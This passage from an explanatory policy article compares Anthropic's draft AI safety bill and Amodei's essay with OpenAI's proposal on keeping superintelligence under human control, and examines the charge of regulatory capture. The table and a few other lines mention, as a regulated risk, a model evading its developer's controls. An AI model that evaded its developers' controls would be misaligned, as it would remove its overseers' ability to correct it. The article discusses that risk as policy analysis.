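5. The government could block training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in words that WPXI quotes. A qualified agency would set the thresholds.

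The second and fifth principles would make the most difference, because they would take the final decision away from the developer. They would also cover training and internal use, where a dangerous model could do harm before the public knew it existed. But most of the fifth principle's effect depends on the thresholds, and Amodei gave no figures for them.

Under a weaker scheme, evaluators couldn't stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found this problem in one proposed framework that would send every frontier model to CAISI, a government testing centre, before release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed CAISI would check very little even if the law required every model to be tested.

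The essay also asks for more than a draft bill Anthropic had shown lawmakers by mid-October. Politico obtained the draft, and two reports drew on its account: CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The procedural detail in the right-hand column below comes from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Amodei.

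| | Draft bill (October) | Amodei's essay (November) |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | If it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | If the risk was unacceptable, or the model passed a threshold without matching safeguards |
| Causes covered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model evading its developer's controls | Those three, and other national-security risks |
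| Who would decide | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | It would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | States could go further "in most areas" |

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* makes the draft sound worse than it was, because a judge could act on an "imminent" risk before anyone had died. That requirement is still strict, though. It might not cover a model that could help someone build a weapon in two years' time, even if almost everyone agreed that the model shouldn't be on sale.

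Under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Truthout called this a conflict of interest, and the condition doesn't remove it, because a developer could still decline to rehire an evaluator that wrote a harsh report. If an evaluator found an imminent risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a judge.

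The draft would also have stopped any other federal agency or officer from suspending a model. Anthropic had an interest in this, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The clause also has a good public-interest defence, because officials who can suspend a company's main product without going to court could use that power against a company they dislike for other reasons. The Trump administration had already banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

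An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft reflected a policy framework the company had published in June. Anthropic had also written that month that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so overriding some state rules wasn't strictly a reversal. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives. Amodei's view may have changed between October and the essay, or he may have found it easier to be strict in an essay than in a bill. Anthropic's next draft would help show which explanation is right.

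Some critics think even the essay is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI had already asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules, including testing before release, independent assessment and incident reports (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside safety reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

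OpenAI's post of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, is less specific. In it, Altman and Brockman propose that the industry share two standards. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could change over time. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman name no body to set or enforce the limits. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

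OpenAI suggested measuring when a model reaches a threshold by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a 10% chance has a perplexity of about 10, while one that gives it a 20% chance has a perplexity of about 5, so a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI regards this as its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and has decided to publish its own progress over time even though the figures are commercially sensitive.

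A single perplexity figure would be harder to argue about than "severe" or "acceptable", and it would let outsiders see roughly how fast OpenAI was moving. But companies could compare their figures only if they all used the same text, divided it up in the same way, and kept it out of their training data. Perplexity can also fail to reflect new dangers, because developers now train models much further on completing tasks, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text.

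Congress has yet to pass a federal law on AI safety, and Trump has dismissed calls to slow down. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections and growing public concern have made a safety law a little more likely.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the government to regulate it for the industry's benefit. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, has accused Anthropic of this most often. In October 2025 he said the company had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he called the proposed standards body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He thought the term "self-regulation" was misleading,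 because the body would report to the government and approve models before release. He said models would wait in line for testing and China would overtake the United States.

The economic part of this argument is sound. Testing and paperwork costing $50 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $500 million. Amodei would address this by exempting companies that aren't at the frontier. This helps most start-ups, but the few that do well would face the cost just as they became serious competitors.

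A queue for testing is also a fair worry, even though the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers. Google alone released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If all five developers kept up that pace, the testers would have about 20 models to examine in five weeks. They would need either a lot more staff or a rule that lets minor updates through.

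Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow from this, though. A rule can benefit the companies that asked for it and still be a good rule. Large drug companies gain from licensing rules that small competitors find hard to meet, but few people would therefore want pharmacies to sell untested drugs. In May 2025, Sacks called loss of control over AI a legitimate worry but said that no evidence supported the level of alarm. The incidents of summer 2026 have since provided some evidence for it.

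Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objected that Amodei writes at length about how to make AI behave but never about how to make the officials who control it behave. Amodei does propose limits on their power, including a defined process for blocking a model, but how well that process works depends on the officials and courts that apply it.

Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, makes a milder version of the objection. He thinks many people in the industry sincerely believe what they say about safety. But he told Tom's Hardware, for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable and that governments shouldn't let the companies "basically form a safety cartel". A September report by Mozilla had put the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese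 and much cheaper, only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found the timing of the calls to slow down suspicious. She thought the companies had both real safety concerns and commercial worries.

Von Thun wants to keep the companies from deciding what safety means. He prefers something like the European rules, which more people helped shape, along with competition law to stop developers from locking customers in. This answers most of the charge of regulatory capture without giving up on regulation, although there was heavy lobbying over the European rules too.

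Companies can also capture a law by making it too weak, and that describes Anthropic's October draft better than Sacks's account does. A company that wanted to crush small competitors would ask for expensive rules that covered everyone. Anthropic's draft set a high bar for intervention, relied on evaluators paid by the developers, and called for fewer state rules, all of which would ease the burden on the largest developers, including Anthropic. The November essay is harder to explain this way, because its proposal would let the government stop Anthropic from training its own models.

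A company's response to a bill it didn't write is probably better evidence of its motives than its own proposals. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act counts somewhat in its favour, particularly if it keeps supporting the bill when legislators try to make it stricter.
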